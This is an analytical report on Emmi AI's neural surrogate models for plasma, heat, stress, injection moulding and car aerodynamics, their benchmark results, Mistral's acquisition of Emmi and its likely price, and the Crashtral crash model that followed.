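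The paper's main comparison is unfair to these simpler methods, because they were fitted on 48 simulations while GyroSwin was trained on 241. In an appendix that compares them after refitting on all 241, GyroSwin's lead is smaller. Within the training range, GyroSwin's error is still about half that of Gaussian process regression. Outside that range, the large GyroSwin does no better than the regression, and the small one does better than both. That ranking could easily change, because there were only five test simulations and the uncertainties are about 6 to 9 units.

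GyroSwin can also predict details that regression cannot. For the simulations outside the training range, the large model's breakdown of heat flux by wavelength correlated at 0.91 with the solver's, compared with 0.58 for the quasilinear model. GyroSwin's predicted zonal flows were less reliable. They were usually too smooth and too strong, and Paischer and colleagues found them "entirely off" in some test cases.

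#### Stability and cost

The large model's predictions stayed correlated with the solver's for about 110 snapshots, compared with fewer than 20 for the small model trained on 48 simulations. Paischer and colleagues used a very low threshold, counting a prediction as correlated until the coefficient fell below 0.1, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. By the end, the predictions and the solver's results had almost no detail in common, which is hard to avoid in a chaotic system. More usefully, GyroSwin kept the turbulence going. In the competing networks, which were trained on 48 simulations, the turbulence faded away, so their heat-flux errors were all close to 120.

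Paischer and colleagues say GyroSwin is three orders of magnitude faster than the solver. The only figures they give beside this claim, 4,200 billion and 756 billion operations, differ by a factor of less than six. A large speed-up is still plausible, since the large model needs 15 milliseconds per snapshot on one GPU, or about 3 seconds for the 186 snapshots of turbulence in a simulation. Training took 128 GPUs. The simulations treat electrons in a simplified way that halves the computation, so GyroSwin has not yet been tested on the most demanding kind of gyrokinetic simulation.

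### Heat transfer and material stress

The most relevant published work on heat and stress with an Emmi author is *SIMSHIFT* (Setinek, Galletti and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that tests how well neural surrogates perform in settings outside their training range. JKU led the research, and the Linz Center of Mechatronics, a research company, supported it and took part. Brandstetter was again the only author from Emmi.

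The benchmark has four tasks. The first two cover hot rolling, which squeezes a heated metal slab into a thinner sheet, and sheet forming, which bends a metal sheet with a punch. The third is to predict the stress in an electric motor's rotor spinning at bursting speed. The fourth is to predict how air carries heat away from the fins of a heatsink, which cools electronics. The first three tasks use two-dimensional simulations with fewer than 10,000 nodes on average, while the heatsink simulations are three-dimensional and have about 4.4 million.

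Setinek and colleagues trained a separate network for each task, then tried to improve its predictions outside the training range through domain adaptation. The network receives the settings of the new simulations but not the solver's results. Training minimises

prediction error + λ × (difference between the ranges),

where the second term measures how differently the network represents the old and new settings, and λ sets its weight. The normalised errors for a medium-sized shift were:

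| Task | Network | Within range, adapted | Outside, not adapted | Outside, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hot rolling | GraphSAGE | 0.020 | 0.261 | 0.199 |
| Sheet forming | Transolver | 0.053 | 0.072 | 0.055 |
| Motor rotor | Transolver | 0.044 | 0.057 | 0.043 |
| Heatsink | PointNet | 0.315 | 0.490 | 0.365 |
| Heatsink | UPT | 0.184 | 0.556 | 0.406 |

For the rotor, adaptation removed the gap, and the error in stress along a line through the part was 4%. For hot rolling, the error outside the range was still ten times the error within it.

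In sheet forming, adaptation reduced Transolver's overall error by about a quarter but raised its error for stress along the centre line from 0.032 to 0.132. An engineer who wanted to know whether the sheet would fail would have been better off using the unadapted model.

UPT was the only Emmi design in the benchmark, and Setinek and colleagues tested it only on the heatsink. It did about as well as Transolver there, with a 2.3% error in temperature along a line through the heatsink. The solver, OpenFOAM, works in kelvin, so the error is probably about 7 degrees near room temperature, enough to matter in cooling electronics. *Stabilizing Test-Time Adaptation of High-Dimensional Simulation Surrogates via D-Optimal Statistics* (2026) later used the same four tasks to test a method for adapting networks after training, and the method did better than two established ones.

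Apart from this benchmark, Emmi appears to have published no test of heat transfer or of stress in solids before May 2026. Mistral lists seven works as the basis of its Physics AI, and SIMSHIFT isn't among them. Five of the seven are mainly about fluid flow or general methods for simulating it, one is about grains and one is about plasma. Emmi may have built confidential heat or stress models for customers, but outsiders can't check their accuracy.

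### Separate models for separate problems

None of these publications describes a single trained network that handles several kinds of physics. Even the hopper and the fluidised bed, which both involve grains, have separate models with separate weights.

Brandstetter's claim about generality may mean only that the same design works in many fields with few changes. The evidence for that is mixed. NeuralDEM and AB-UPT both use UPT's method of pooling points into tokens and reading out predictions by cross-attention, but the hopper model has no encoder, the fluidised-bed model needed extra branches, and GyroSwin has a different design. Alkin and colleagues call NeuralDEM's architecture a flexible framework and expect some uses to need additional components.

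With a reusable design, a customer saves research time but still has to run the solver to produce training data. The hopper model needed 800 training simulations, the fluidised bed 360 and the best plasma models 241. A manufacturer that wants to predict stress in a bracket would probably need hundreds of its own simulations, because Emmi has published nothing showing that training on airflow reduces the number.

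Emmi published no experiment that trained one network on several kinds of physics and then checked whether it needed fewer simulations to learn a new kind than a network trained from scratch. The model that Mistral released after the purchase does predict stress, but it is also specialised, for car crashes.

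## Use in industry and comparisons by others

When Mistral announced the purchase, Brandstetter said Emmi had worked on "the real-time stabilization of power grids", injection moulding and automotive safety testing. The announcement gives no partners or results for any of them. Injection moulding is by far the best documented elsewhere, with a named partner, a product on the market and some performance figures.

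### Injection moulding with SIMCON

An injection-moulding machine pushes molten plastic into a cold metal mould through openings called gates. Engineers choose the plastic, the injection speed and the position of the gates before a toolmaker cuts the mould, because changes to the steel are expensive. One danger is that the plastic solidifies before it has filled the mould. For a simple liquid in a flat channel, the pressure needed to push it through is

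Δp = 12ηLQ / (wh³),

where η is the viscosity, Q the volume flowing per second, and L, w and h the channel's length, width and thickness. Moving a gate so that the plastic travels half as far halves the pressure. A frozen layer that narrows the channel by a fifth nearly doubles it, since 1/0.8³ ≈ 1.95. Real plastic also flows more easily the faster it moves and less easily as it cools, so engineers need a solver to work out the result.

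Emmi's model for this task, NeuralMould, is a variant of AB-UPT. The user supplies the mould's shape, the gate positions, the material and the process settings, and the model predicts pressure, temperature and shear rate as the plastic spreads. When Emmi AI announced the model in February 2026, it said it had built NeuralMould with SIMCON and trained it on more than a million simulated fillings covering thousands of materials.

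The published speed-ups are inconsistent. Emmi AI advertises a factor of 200, but the run times on the same page, 30 minutes to an hour for a solver and 1 to 2 seconds for NeuralMould, imply a factor of 900 to 3,600. SIMCON says "up to 1000 times". At the published run times, an engineer could try 100 gate positions in about three minutes instead of 50 to 100 hours.

The accuracy figure, "consistent 5% relative errors", is harder to interpret because Emmi doesn't say which quantity it refers to or what the error is divided by. For plastic at 230°C, a 5% error is about 12 degrees if the model works in Celsius and 25 if it works in kelvin. Emmi also mentions tests on more than 1,000 real company products but gives no separate results for them. It does show the predicted filling of one part, whose shape came from the toolmaker Richter Werkzeugbau.

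In March 2026 SIMCON launched the model as Cadmould AI Solver. SIMCON recommends it for comparing designs early on and tells engineers to run the conventional solver before they approve a mould for manufacturing. The model predicts how the mould fills, but at launch it did not yet predict shrinkage or warping, which determine whether the finished part has the right shape. SIMCON also says the model handles new kinds of part without retraining. That would be a clear advance on Emmi's car models, but the launch announcement includes no error figures for such parts.

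The launch is good evidence that SIMCON, a specialist that has sold moulding software for more than 30 years, found a use for Emmi's work. A poor model would damage SIMCON's standing with existing customers, but the company also earns money from the product, so its accuracy claims aren't independent. It offered a free browser preview and invited manufacturers to test the model on their own parts. Results from those tests would be much stronger evidence.

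### Power grids

Emmi published much less about power grids. It lists power transformers, which change the voltage of electricity, among the fields for its models, so the grid work may have been about predicting how hot transformers get. This is only a guess, because "stabilization" more often means keeping a grid's voltage and frequency steady.

Heat damages a transformer's insulation, so grid operators limit the current. The heat produced in the windings rises with the square of the current, so a 20% overload produces 44% more. But a large transformer takes hours to warm up, and a short overload may do no harm. An operator with a fast and accurate temperature prediction could decide how long to allow an overload.

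Two sources show demand for such predictions, though neither concerns Emmi's models. NVIDIA's *Enabling More Resilient Grids With Physics and Data-Driven ML Virtual Sensors* presents controlled overloading as a way to relieve congested grids without costly new equipment. LF Energy's *Making Our Power Grid Sweat* (2026) describes how staff at the grid operator Alliander use temperature models to find spare capacity in transformers.

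### Crash tests before the sale

With a fast crash surrogate, carmakers could compare many more thicknesses and shapes for a part before running the solver. *High-Fidelity Industrial Crash Dynamics Prediction via Geometry-Aware Operator Learning* (2026), which tests a network unrelated to Emmi's, states that such a surrogate has to predict position, velocity and acceleration, including where people sit.

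Acceleration is the hardest of these because small ripples in the predicted position become large when converted to acceleration. If the position error oscillates with amplitude A and frequency f, the acceleration error reaches

A(2πf)².

A ripple of 1 mm at 100 cycles per second gives an acceleration error of about 395 m/s², or 40 times gravity. A surrogate can therefore place every part of the car to within a millimetre and still be useless for estimating injuries.

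Emmi appears to have published no crash simulation results before the sale, so outsiders can judge its expertise in crash simulation only from the model that Mistral released afterwards.

### Billions of cells and unnamed customers

Emmi's website said that its models scale "to billions of mesh cells on a single GPU". The largest published case is much smaller. Mistral's list of Emmi's research gives 9 million surface cells and 140 million volume cells for AB-UPT. Industry does use larger meshes. *Fluid Intelligence* (Ashton, Brandstetter and Mishra, 2025) puts modern simulations at hundreds of millions to billions of cells.

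AB-UPT could probably process a mesh of a billion cells. This would take around 13 minutes at the speed of the SUV surrogate, which processed about 45 million cells in 34 seconds. Emmi has published no accuracy figures for a mesh of that size.

Emmi AI also claims on its website that "Others approximate. We solve the actual physics", which is false because every neural surrogate is an approximation. On the same page, it promises to support engineers' existing workflows "instead of replacing them", which contradicts its statement on the home page that the models "replace solvers".

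The website also claimed that Emmi was "powering Fortune 500 engineering teams". The Fortune 500 is a ranking of the largest American companies, but Emmi's fact sheet describes its customers as "leading European industrial groups". Emmi names no customers in either place. SIMCON is a software company, and Richter Werkzeugbau is credited only with supplying a shape. The metal producers Plansee and voestalpine take part in a research project with Emmi, but that doesn't make them customers. Large manufacturers often forbid suppliers to name them, so the missing names are only weak evidence against the claim.

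### AB-UPT in CarBench

Tests by other groups show how a model performs on data that its developers didn't choose. The most thorough one for AB-UPT is *CarBench*, by Elrefaie, Shu and colleagues at MIT and the Toyota Research Institute. They used DrivAerNet++, a set of RANS simulations of cars derived from eight base shapes, with 5,819 cars for training and 1,154 for testing. The models had to predict only the pressure on the surface. These are some of the results:

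| Model | Relative L2 error | Mean absolute error (m²/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| AB-UPT, trained by Emmi | 13.6% | 10.8 |
| TransolverLarge | 14.6% | 12.2 |
| Transolver | 15.0% | 12.8 |
| AB-UPT, retrained for CarBench | 15.4% | 12.6 |
| Transolver++ | 15.7% | 13.7 |
| TripNet | 16.2% | 13.5 |
| PointTransformer | 19.1% | 17.1 |
| PointNet | 38.0% | 31.1 |

(The solver gives pressure divided by air density, hence the unit. Multiplying by 1.2 gives roughly the error in pascals.)

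AB-UPT came first in CarBench's main ranking and was more accurate than TransolverLarge on 89% of the test cars. But that ranking used a network Emmi had trained. When the CarBench team trained AB-UPT from scratch, following Emmi's documented settings as closely as they could, it ranked below both TransolverLarge and Transolver on the L2 measure.

The team trained each model only once, so chance may have affected the results. The results also depend on training settings. TransolverLarge's error rose from 14.6% to 15.6% when the team trained it with settings shared by all the models, a change as large as AB-UPT's lead over it. *CarBench* is good evidence that AB-UPT is among the most accurate models for this task, but it doesn't show that its design is better than Transolver's. The benchmark also wasn't fully independent of Emmi, because Brandstetter and his colleague Richard Kurle supplied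 the trained network and Kurle gave feedback on the benchmarking methods.

AB-UPT's 13.6% error on DrivAerNet++ is also much higher than the 3.8% that Emmi reported on DrivAerML. The cars in DrivAerNet++ are far more varied, and the network used 512 anchors instead of 16,384. A few extreme points also inflate the L2 error in this dataset. When the team left out the worst 0.01% of surface points, Transolver's mean squared error fell by 16%.

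The benchmark supports Emmi's claim that AB-UPT can predict a full mesh from a small sample of points. On a subset of 61 cars, the error was 13.1% at 10,000 points and 13.5% on the whole surface, which has about 455,000 points on average. Transolver's accuracy held up just as well, but the team had to split each car into dozens of batches and run the whole network on each, whereas AB-UPT encoded each shape only once. AB-UPT also used 0.27 GB of memory in the main test, compared with 1.68 GB for TransolverLarge.

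### Rivals on wings and new vehicles

A competing network, FSAN, did slightly better than AB-UPT on Emmi's own wing simulations. *FSAN* (2026) compares the two on the first 1,000 samples of Emmi-Wing, the transonic dataset from *Going with the Speed of Sound*, with 800 for training and 200 for testing. AB-UPT's relative L2 error for surface pressure was 7.6%. FSAN's was slightly lower, although its developers had reduced the network to 7.9 million weights, compared with AB-UPT's 8.9 million.

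FSAN's developers stress that their network learns from surface data alone, while AB-UPT also needed data on the surrounding air, which takes up about 5 terabytes for the full dataset. Leaving out the air data is a real saving, but AB-UPT can do that too. *Adapting Automotive Aerodynamics Surrogates to New Vehicle Families via Transfer Learning* (2026) uses a version with only the surface branch, which would have made for a fairer comparison. The test also used only a small part of the dataset, and FSAN's developers had an interest in their own model winning, as Emmi did in its own tests.

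The transfer-learning study starts from AB-UPT to predict drag on new families of vehicles. Its version has 61 million weights, about ten times as many as the one in *CarBench*. Other researchers' decision to build on AB-UPT suggests that they found it practical, but it is weak evidence of how the model ranks against rivals.

*SMART* (2026), on another competing surrogate, treats AB-UPT as two models, one that takes its anchors from the solver's mesh and one that doesn't.

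### From a benchmark score to routine use

*Fluid Intelligence*, by Brandstetter, Neil Ashton of Nvidia and Siddhartha Mishra of ETH Zurich, describes the steps of an industrial airflow simulation and shows that a benchmark leaves out much of the process.

The first obstacle is the CAD model, because a solver needs a closed surface without gaps or overlaps, and raw CAD models often have both. According to Ashton and colleagues, repairing them by hand can take weeks. Software can instead wrap a new surface around the model, but this changes the shape slightly. The public datasets contain shapes that already work in a solver, so the benchmarks don't test a surrogate on faulty CAD files. AB-UPT can sample points from a surface that isn't perfectly closed, but gaps and hidden internal parts could still cause errors in its predictions.

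Clean-up also limits the time a surrogate saves. If repairs take two weeks and the solver takes 40 hours, replacing the solver with a 34-second prediction shortens the job by only about 11%. The saving is much greater for later variants, because engineers can make them by deforming the repaired shape.

Another difficulty is that companies don't all solve the same equations. Every turbulence method changes the equations, and engineers may add physics such as chemical reactions. A surrogate trained on one company's simulations learns that company's choices along with the physics. Ashton and colleagues conclude that a general model would need information about which choices apply to each case. *CarBench* avoids the problem by using a single turbulence method.

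Operating conditions add to the difficulty because an aircraft maker needs results for many combinations of speed, altitude and angle. Ashton and colleagues estimate that one shape can have hundreds or thousands of possible boundary-condition variables. *CarBench* uses the same air speed and direction for every car.

Even with these conditions fixed, a new body type can cause large errors. CarBench trained Transolver on estates and notchbacks (cars with a separate boot) and tested it on fastbacks. The error was 49%, compared with 15% in the main test. Training on fastbacks and testing on the other two types gave 25%, but that training set was nearly twice as large, so the results don't show how much of the difference came from the shapes. CarBench didn't run this test on AB-UPT.

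Ashton and colleagues, including Emmi's chief scientist, argue that the best route to a general model is to train it on accurate simulations of how a flow changes over time. Emmi's published car and aircraft models learned to predict only a single steady or averaged flow for each case, so by this argument a general airflow model would need a different kind of training data.

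## The sale to Mistral and its price

Mistral AI, a Paris company founded in 2023, develops language models that customers can download, adapt and run on their own servers. It is Europe's best-known company of this kind but is far smaller than its American rivals. In *French AI company Mistral hits $24 billion valuation in funding round*, Landauro and Howcroft put Anthropic's valuation in September 2026 at nearly 40 times Mistral's.

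### From a meeting to a contract

The sale began with a meeting between Brandstetter and Arthur Mensch, Mistral's co-founder and chief executive. The decision came ten days later, but turning it into a contract took more work. The law firm DORDA lists eight firms, including itself, that worked on the deal in Austria and France, and quotes Mikelsons on "countless late night iterations".

On Tuesday 19 May 2026 Mistral announced that it had signed a definitive agreement to buy Emmi, and LIAA published the press release that day. The version on Mistral's website is dated Saturday 23 May, but its opening words place the agreement in "this week", so the later date is that of the web page, not the deal.

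A definitive agreement is a binding contract to buy, but ownership changes hands only at the closing, once both sides have met the contract's conditions. Some of the first reports did not make this distinction. Tech.eu's *Mistral acquires Austria’s Emmi AI*, for example, treated the purchase as complete.

None of the announcements gives a date for the closing, and they differ on when the staff would move. Mistral AI expected them to join in May, while Tech.eu reported "later this year". DORDA tied the move to the closing. If all three refer to the same step and Mistral kept to its plan, the deal closed within twelve days of the announcement. That would be fast, but a French buyer did not face the Austrian investment screening that an American one would have. The screening law counts AI among the sensitive technologies and covers buyers from outside the EU, the European Economic Area and Switzerland.

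### Why Mistral wanted Emmi

Mistral had built its business on language models and lacked Emmi's expertise in physics, which it wanted in order to win industrial customers. Mensch has described heavy industry as "overlooked by the industry", meaning other AI companies. According to The Next Web, the purchase is a way for Mistral to establish itself in a market where the American laboratories have so far shown less interest.

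Mistral already had a major industrial investor when it bought Emmi AI. The Dutch company ASML, which makes the machines that print computer chips, had invested 1.3 billion euros in Mistral in 2025. That was most of the 1.7 billion Mistral raised in the round, according to Leprince-Ringuet (2026), in *Mistral in talks to raise at €20bn valuation, reports say*. By December 2026, Mistral claimed to have won ten leading manufacturers as partners that year, including five of Europe's ten largest industrial companies. It did not name them in that claim, and some may have signed before the purchase.

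Mistral planned to combine its language models with Emmi's physics models to build AI agents for engineers. An agent is a language model that carries out a task in many steps, using other software along the way. It can edit a design file or start a solver, but it can't work out the pressure at millions of points on a car body. With a conventional solver, an agent would spend nearly all its time waiting for results. Emmi's SUV surrogate takes about 2 seconds per car surface, so an agent could in principle test 1,800 shapes in an hour. Mistral also expected the purchase to help its basic research, partly through access to industrial data.

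In September 2025 Sifted, a news site about European startups, found a deleted job advertisement showing that Mistral intended to make acquisitions. Mistral bought Koyeb, a French cloud-software startup, in February 2026, and Emmi was its second purchase.

### Why Emmi sold

Emmi wanted customers and computing power, which it needed mainly for solver runs. At roughly $2,000 per simulation, the cost for each DrivAerML car, its whole seed round would have paid for fewer than 9,000 simulations. A large engineering model that works on new vehicles would probably need many more, since Mistral's later crash model used 55,049.

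Emmi was also short of customers, because it had relied on its publications to attract them. Mistral had a sales force and, by September 2026, more than 125 customers.

Brandstetter called the deal an acqui-hire, which means buying a company mainly for its people. Mistral went on building physics models, although the term usually refers to a small purchase after which the buyer drops the product. The emphasis on people does fit. Emmi had published AB-UPT's design in detail, so Mistral could have rebuilt the model without buying anything. But when the CarBench researchers trained a version from Emmi's documented settings, it was less accurate than Emmi's own. The gap may be partly chance, but it is what one would expect if Emmi's staff knew things about training these models that they hadn't written down.

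Emmi also deliberately looked for a European partner, according to *Mistral AI is taking over Emmi AI*, a page from Austria's trade promotion service, Advantage Austria. The page says there were "almost certainly higher offers", but it names no other bidder and gives no sum, and "almost certainly" reads like an inference. The preference for Europe is easier to believe, since Brandstetter had wanted to make Linz a centre for this work before Emmi existed.

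### Staff, the Linz office and the name

The whole team was to join Mistral's Science and Applied AI groups. Invest in Austria reported in May that Brandstetter's new title was Vice President, AI for Science, and that he was responsible for AI in both basic research and industrial engineering. According to *European AI hub*, the Italian site Startupbusiness' account of a report by the Austrian broadcaster ORF, Just and Mikelsons were to look after clients. This roughly matches their roles at Emmi.

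Linz became an official Mistral location alongside Paris, London, Amsterdam, Munich, San Francisco and Singapore. Brandstetter expected the workforce to grow from 30 to 50, but he gave no deadline, and neither company has publicly committed to that number. Mistral said it would hire locally and invest more in Austria, Germany and Lithuania, so some of the new jobs could be outside Austria.

Mistral did not promise in its announcement to keep the Emmi name. The crash model it released in December is called Mistral Crash Dynamics, or Crashtral for short.

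### What Mistral paid

Neither company has disclosed the price. Among Austria's state agencies, Invest in Austria cited insiders who put it in the hundreds of millions of euros, and Advantage Austria mentioned a nine-figure sum. French Tech Journal's *Mistral AI Buys Vienna's Emmi AI* cites unnamed sources who put it at close to 300 million euros in cash and shares. Sifted reported up to 330 million, also in cash and shares, based on documents it had seen. The Austrian startup site Trending Topics repeated Sifted's figure, so its report isn't independent confirmation.

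Documents are better evidence than unnamed sources, who may be guessing or may gain from a high number. The words "up to" suggest a maximum, part of which may depend on later conditions, such as the founders staying for a few years. The two figures could then describe the same deal, with about 300 million fixed and the rest conditional, although nothing published confirms this.

Ground News' *French AI Giant Acquires Startup Co-Founded by Latvian Entrepreneur* (2026) gives a higher price. It summarises an article from Vienna that reported a "mid-three-digit million" sum, which in German-language business reporting usually means roughly 400 to 600 million. The summary gives no source for the figure, and a reporter who had heard only "three-digit millions" could easily have added "mid" without evidence for it. The best-supported estimate is 300 to 330 million.

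Mistral paid 300 million euros for Emmi, which is 20 times the 15 million that Emmi had raised from investors thirteen months earlier and about 8.6 million for each of its 35 team members. The price was also about twelve times what Mistral paid for Koyeb, an estimated 24.3 million euros according to French Tech Journal. Invest in Austria ranks the sale among the largest ever of an Austrian startup. The seed investors' return is unknown because nobody has published how much of Emmi they owned. If they held 20%, for instance, they would have received 60 million euros, four times what they had invested.

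### What payment in shares means

A price of 300 million euros is a fixed sum only if the buyer pays it in cash. Mistral is not listed on a stock exchange, so the value of any shares it handed over depends on what investors later agree to pay for them:

later value = cash + value of the shares at the sale × (later share price ÷ share price at the sale).

Both share prices can be estimated from Mistral's funding rounds. In September 2025 investors valued the company at 11.7 billion euros. A year later they put in another 3 billion at a valuation of about 21 billion. KIberblick's *Mistral* (2026) gives the later figure as a post-money valuation, which includes the 3 billion of new cash. The existing shares were therefore worth about 18 billion, so they had gained less than the 79% rise in the company's valuation.

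The figure for 2025 was post-money too, to judge by Sifted's *Mistral set to close funding round at €11.6bn valuation* (2025), published days before that round closed. Each share therefore rose by a factor of about

18 / 11.7 ≈ 1.54,

or 54%. The true rise was probably somewhat smaller, because any new shares that Mistral issued in between, including those for Emmi, divided the same 18 billion among more shares.

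The sellers' gain or loss also depends on the valuation of Mistral that the two sides used in May to decide how many shares to give for Emmi. That figure is not public. They could have used the official 11.7 billion euros, which was then eight months old, or something higher. On 12 June, less than four weeks after the announcement, Leprince-Ringuet relayed a Bloomberg report that Mistral was discussing a new round at a valuation of around 20 billion euros. One forecast in May had put the valuation near 36 to 40 billion.

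The table shows what a price of 300 million euros would have been worth in September 2026 under different assumptions about the cash and about the valuation used for the shares:

| Cash | Shares | Priced at €11.7 billion | Priced at €18 billion | Priced at €36 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €60 million | €240 million | €429 million | €300 million | €180 million |
| €150 million | €150 million | €381 million | €300 million | €225 million |
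| €240 million | €60 million | €332 million | €300 million | €270 million |

If Mistral paid mostly in shares, the same headline price could have become 429 million or 180 million within four months. More cash would narrow that range. The split between cash and shares is unknown, but Startupbusiness reports that most of the payment was expected to be in shares, which would put the deal nearer the top row.

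The forecast in May could have misled the sellers even if they got their shares at the old valuation. Someone who received 240 million euros in shares at a valuation of 11.7 billion, and believed that Mistral would soon be worth 36 billion, would have expected the shares to grow to about 740 million. By September they were worth about 370 million, which was half of what the forecast implied but still a large gain in four months.

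These are also paper values, and Emmi's former owners may find it hard to sell their shares until Mistral lists on a stock market or lets shareholders sell privately. Mistral's chief financial officer, Johan Bergqvist, told Landauro and Howcroft in September that the company was not in talks about a listing. A headline valuation can also overstate the value of older shares. It applies the price of the newest shares to all of them, although investors in late rounds often get extra rights, such as being paid first if the company is sold cheaply.

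Mistral's purchase of Pimento, which makes online marketing campaigns, in September 2026 gives some idea of how it pays for companies. *Mistral makes third acquisition of 2026* (Kitson, 2026) cites a breakdown of 3.6 million euros in cash for 48% of the company and 244,786 new Mistral shares for the rest, for a total of 12.7 million euros. That implies the shares were valued at about 9.1 million euros, or 37 euros each, and made up 72% of the price. The same proportions would have given Emmi's owners about 85 million euros in cash and 215 million in shares, but this is a rough estimate based on one much smaller deal.

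According to the Pimento figures, the owners paid in shares received about 175,000 euros for each percent of the company, while those paid in cash received only 75,000. Perhaps the shares went to founders and were partly a reward for staying on, or perhaps the owners paid in cash accepted less in exchange for certainty. Emmi's sellers included its three founders, four venture funds and NXAI, but how they divided the cash and shares is not public.

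### Selling early to a buyer abroad

Austrian politicians and officials welcomed the sale. The economy minister, Wolfgang Hattmannsdorfer, called Linz a "beacon of hope for industrial AI in Europe". He argued that Europe has to become less dependent on the United States and China by strengthening European companies such as Mistral. Thomas Stelzer, the governor of Upper Austria, took the sale as proof that his province attracts international technology companies, and Stefan Koch, the rector of JKU, saw it as proof of the quality of the university's research.

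All of them had reason to praise the deal publicly, since it reflected well on institutions they run. So did Lukas Herrmann, the DORDA partner who led the legal work for Emmi and its founders. He called the sale "groundbreaking" for venture capital in Austria because he saw it as a sign that founders there can build an AI company of international importance and sell it. His point has some merit, since venture funds need sales like this to pay back their own investors, and people who have made money from one startup often finance the next.

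Elisabeth Zehetner, the state secretary responsible for startups, was more guarded. She saw a new European AI hub in the deal, but said the region would benefit "if the expertise, the team and the growth prospects remain" there. Her condition reflects the main argument against selling to a foreign buyer, since decisions about the Linz office now rest with a company that has its headquarters and most of its investors elsewhere. If Mistral ran short of money or lost interest in engineering, it could move or close the office, and Austria would have little say. The office could also shrink without any decision by Mistral, because its specialists could find work in many other places.

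A separate objection is that Emmi's owners sold too early, after a year and a half, and gave up most of the profit from any later success. Suppose they received 240 million euros in shares at the 11.7 billion valuation, which is about 2% of Mistral. If Emmi's technology later adds 1 billion euros to Mistral's value, their shares gain about 20 million. If Emmi had stayed independent, they would have kept most of the gain, less whatever they had to give new investors.

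That comparison assumes that Emmi could have had the same success alone, which is doubtful. It would have needed another funding round, because its seed money could not buy nearly enough simulations. It also faced competitors with much more money. The Next Web lists Nvidia and Siemens among the companies selling simulation technology to the same customers. In published tests, AB-UPT led the best rival designs by only a small margin, and that lead might not have lasted the years a startup needs to win over carmakers one by one. It was reasonable for the founders to exchange a large stake in a risky company for cash and a small stake in a bigger but also risky one.

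Brandstetter said Mistral had "decided to be bold and take the lead in a new market", according to an ORF report cited by Startupbusiness. He said the two companies together would become the first major AI laboratory devoted to production and engineering, and he expected the Linz office to bring more investment in European AI talent.

The argument for a European buyer grew stronger after the contract was signed. In June 2026 the United States limited foreign access to two of Anthropic's advanced models, and Bergqvist cited the risk of political interference as a reason for Europe to have its own supplier. A carmaker that builds its design process around an AI model has a clear interest in keeping access to it. Mistral is run from Europe, but its independence is limited because much of its money comes from elsewhere. In July Microsoft agreed to spend billions of dollars on Mistral's European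 computing infrastructure. South Korea's Samsung Electronics led Mistral's September funding round together with the American investor PSG Equity and a fund backed by the EU, and funds managed by BlackRock joined as new shareholders.

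## The crash model built at Mistral

On 3 December 2026, just over six months after agreeing to buy Emmi, Mistral announced Mistral Crash Dynamics, or Crashtral, which it calls its first physics foundation model. The model predicts how a vehicle's structure deforms in a frontal impact. It is also the first large test of the idea behind Emmi's large engineering models, that a network trained on many products needs only a little new data for the next one.

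Emmi's clearest connection to Crashtral is Brandstetter, who spoke for the model at its launch as Mistral's vice president of AI for engineering. Dotson (2026), in *Mistral introduces Crashtral to bring physics AI simulations to automotive engineering*, also quotes Neil Ashton, now Mistral's vice president of computational engineering. Ashton was at Nvidia when he and Brandstetter wrote *Fluid Intelligence*, so Mistral's engineering researchers no longer all come from Emmi. The 30 or more people who did come from Emmi probably did much of the work on Crashtral, but they used Mistral's resources, so the model is weak evidence of what Emmi could have built alone.

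Mistral had spent the months in between expanding its engineering business. On 28 May it announced a crash simulation project with BMW, which runs thousands of virtual crashes a week and has an archive of more than a petabyte, according to Fischer in *BMW Group and Mistral AI advance AI in crash simulation*. The aim, according to BMW Group's *AI in crash simulations*, is to analyse these data faster and find patterns earlier, which is a different task from predicting a new crash. In September Mistral opened a Physics AI research hub in Munich. Mistral's *Hallo, Deutschland!* (2026) also describes a partnership with the Technical University of Munich to combine wind-tunnel measurements with airflow simulations, which could help correct the solver's own errors. In October Mistral and Nvidia agreed to develop public benchmarks and open datasets for physics models.

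### Armadillo: parts, patches and connectors

AB-UPT, Emmi's aerodynamics model, takes a random sample of points from a car's surface. Random sampling would probably work badly for a crash, where how a piece of metal moves depends on which part it belongs to and what holds that part in place. Two sheets can lie a millimetre apart and still move separately if no weld joins them. Crashtral's design, called Armadillo, is a transformer that follows a finite element model's structure of nodes, elements and parts.

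The software first divides each part into patches of at most 128 neighbouring elements. It measures distance along the metal, so a patch can't cross the gap between the walls of a hollow beam. Each patch and each part becomes a token. Razzaq reports that this turns about a million elements into about 10,000 tokens. Full attention among the patches takes about 10⁸ comparisons, compared with 10¹² for one token per element.

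Every spot weld, bolt, joint and adhesive bond also gets a token. Patch and part tokens attend across the whole vehicle, but a connector's token exchanges information only with the patches that the connector holds together. Information about a crushed bumper can therefore reach the rail behind it by the same route as the force.

O’Shei (2026) writes in *Mistral brings transformer scaling to crash physics* that the design compresses a mesh of 20 million nodes into a few thousand tokens. With patches of 128 elements, a mesh of that size would need more than 150,000 tokens, so either the patches grow with the mesh or the figure of a few thousand applies only to smaller meshes.

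To predict the deformed shape, the network works from coarse to fine. In simplified form, a node that starts at position x ends up at

x′ = Rx + d + q(x) + r,

where R and d are the rotation and shift of the whole part, q(x) is a correction for the patch and r is a small correction for the single node. The patch correction can include squares of the position, which lets a flat patch curve. This order suits a frontal crash because much of the rear of the vehicle barely deforms. There, R and d account for nearly all the movement, and the finer corrections matter mainly where metal crumples.

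Another part of the network predicts each element's plastic strain (its permanent deformation) and its von Mises stress, a single number that summarises the forces inside the metal. Engineers compare this stress with the limit at which the metal yields.

The user also supplies a time, such as 40 milliseconds after impact, and Crashtral predicts the vehicle's state at that moment in one pass. One of the surrogate models in *Automotive Crash Dynamics Modeling Accelerated with Machine Learning* instead predicted the crash one time step at a time, using each prediction to make the next. Small errors can build up that way, so its developers trained it over many steps to limit them.

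### 55,049 simulated crashes

Mistral generated its training data using ten public vehicle models from the Center for Collision Safety and Analysis (CCSA), an American research centre, and NHTSA, the US road safety agency. In every simulation, the vehicle hits a rigid wall head-on at 56.3 km/h (35 mph), the speed of the frontal test in NHTSA's safety ratings. The team used 39,824 simulations of eight vehicles for pre-training.

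Earlier public work used far less data. Elrefaie and colleagues built CarCrashNet from 825 full-vehicle crashes and more than 14,000 simulations of a single bumper beam hitting a pole. Luminary, the company whose airflow simulations Emmi had used, trained its own crash model on 5,000 simulations of a 2010 Toyota Yaris, according to Develop3D's *Luminary launches Shift-Crash, AI for full-vehicle crash prediction*.

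| Data | Crash simulations | Vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| *Automotive Crash Dynamics Modeling Accelerated with Machine Learning* | 150 (body structure only) | 1 |
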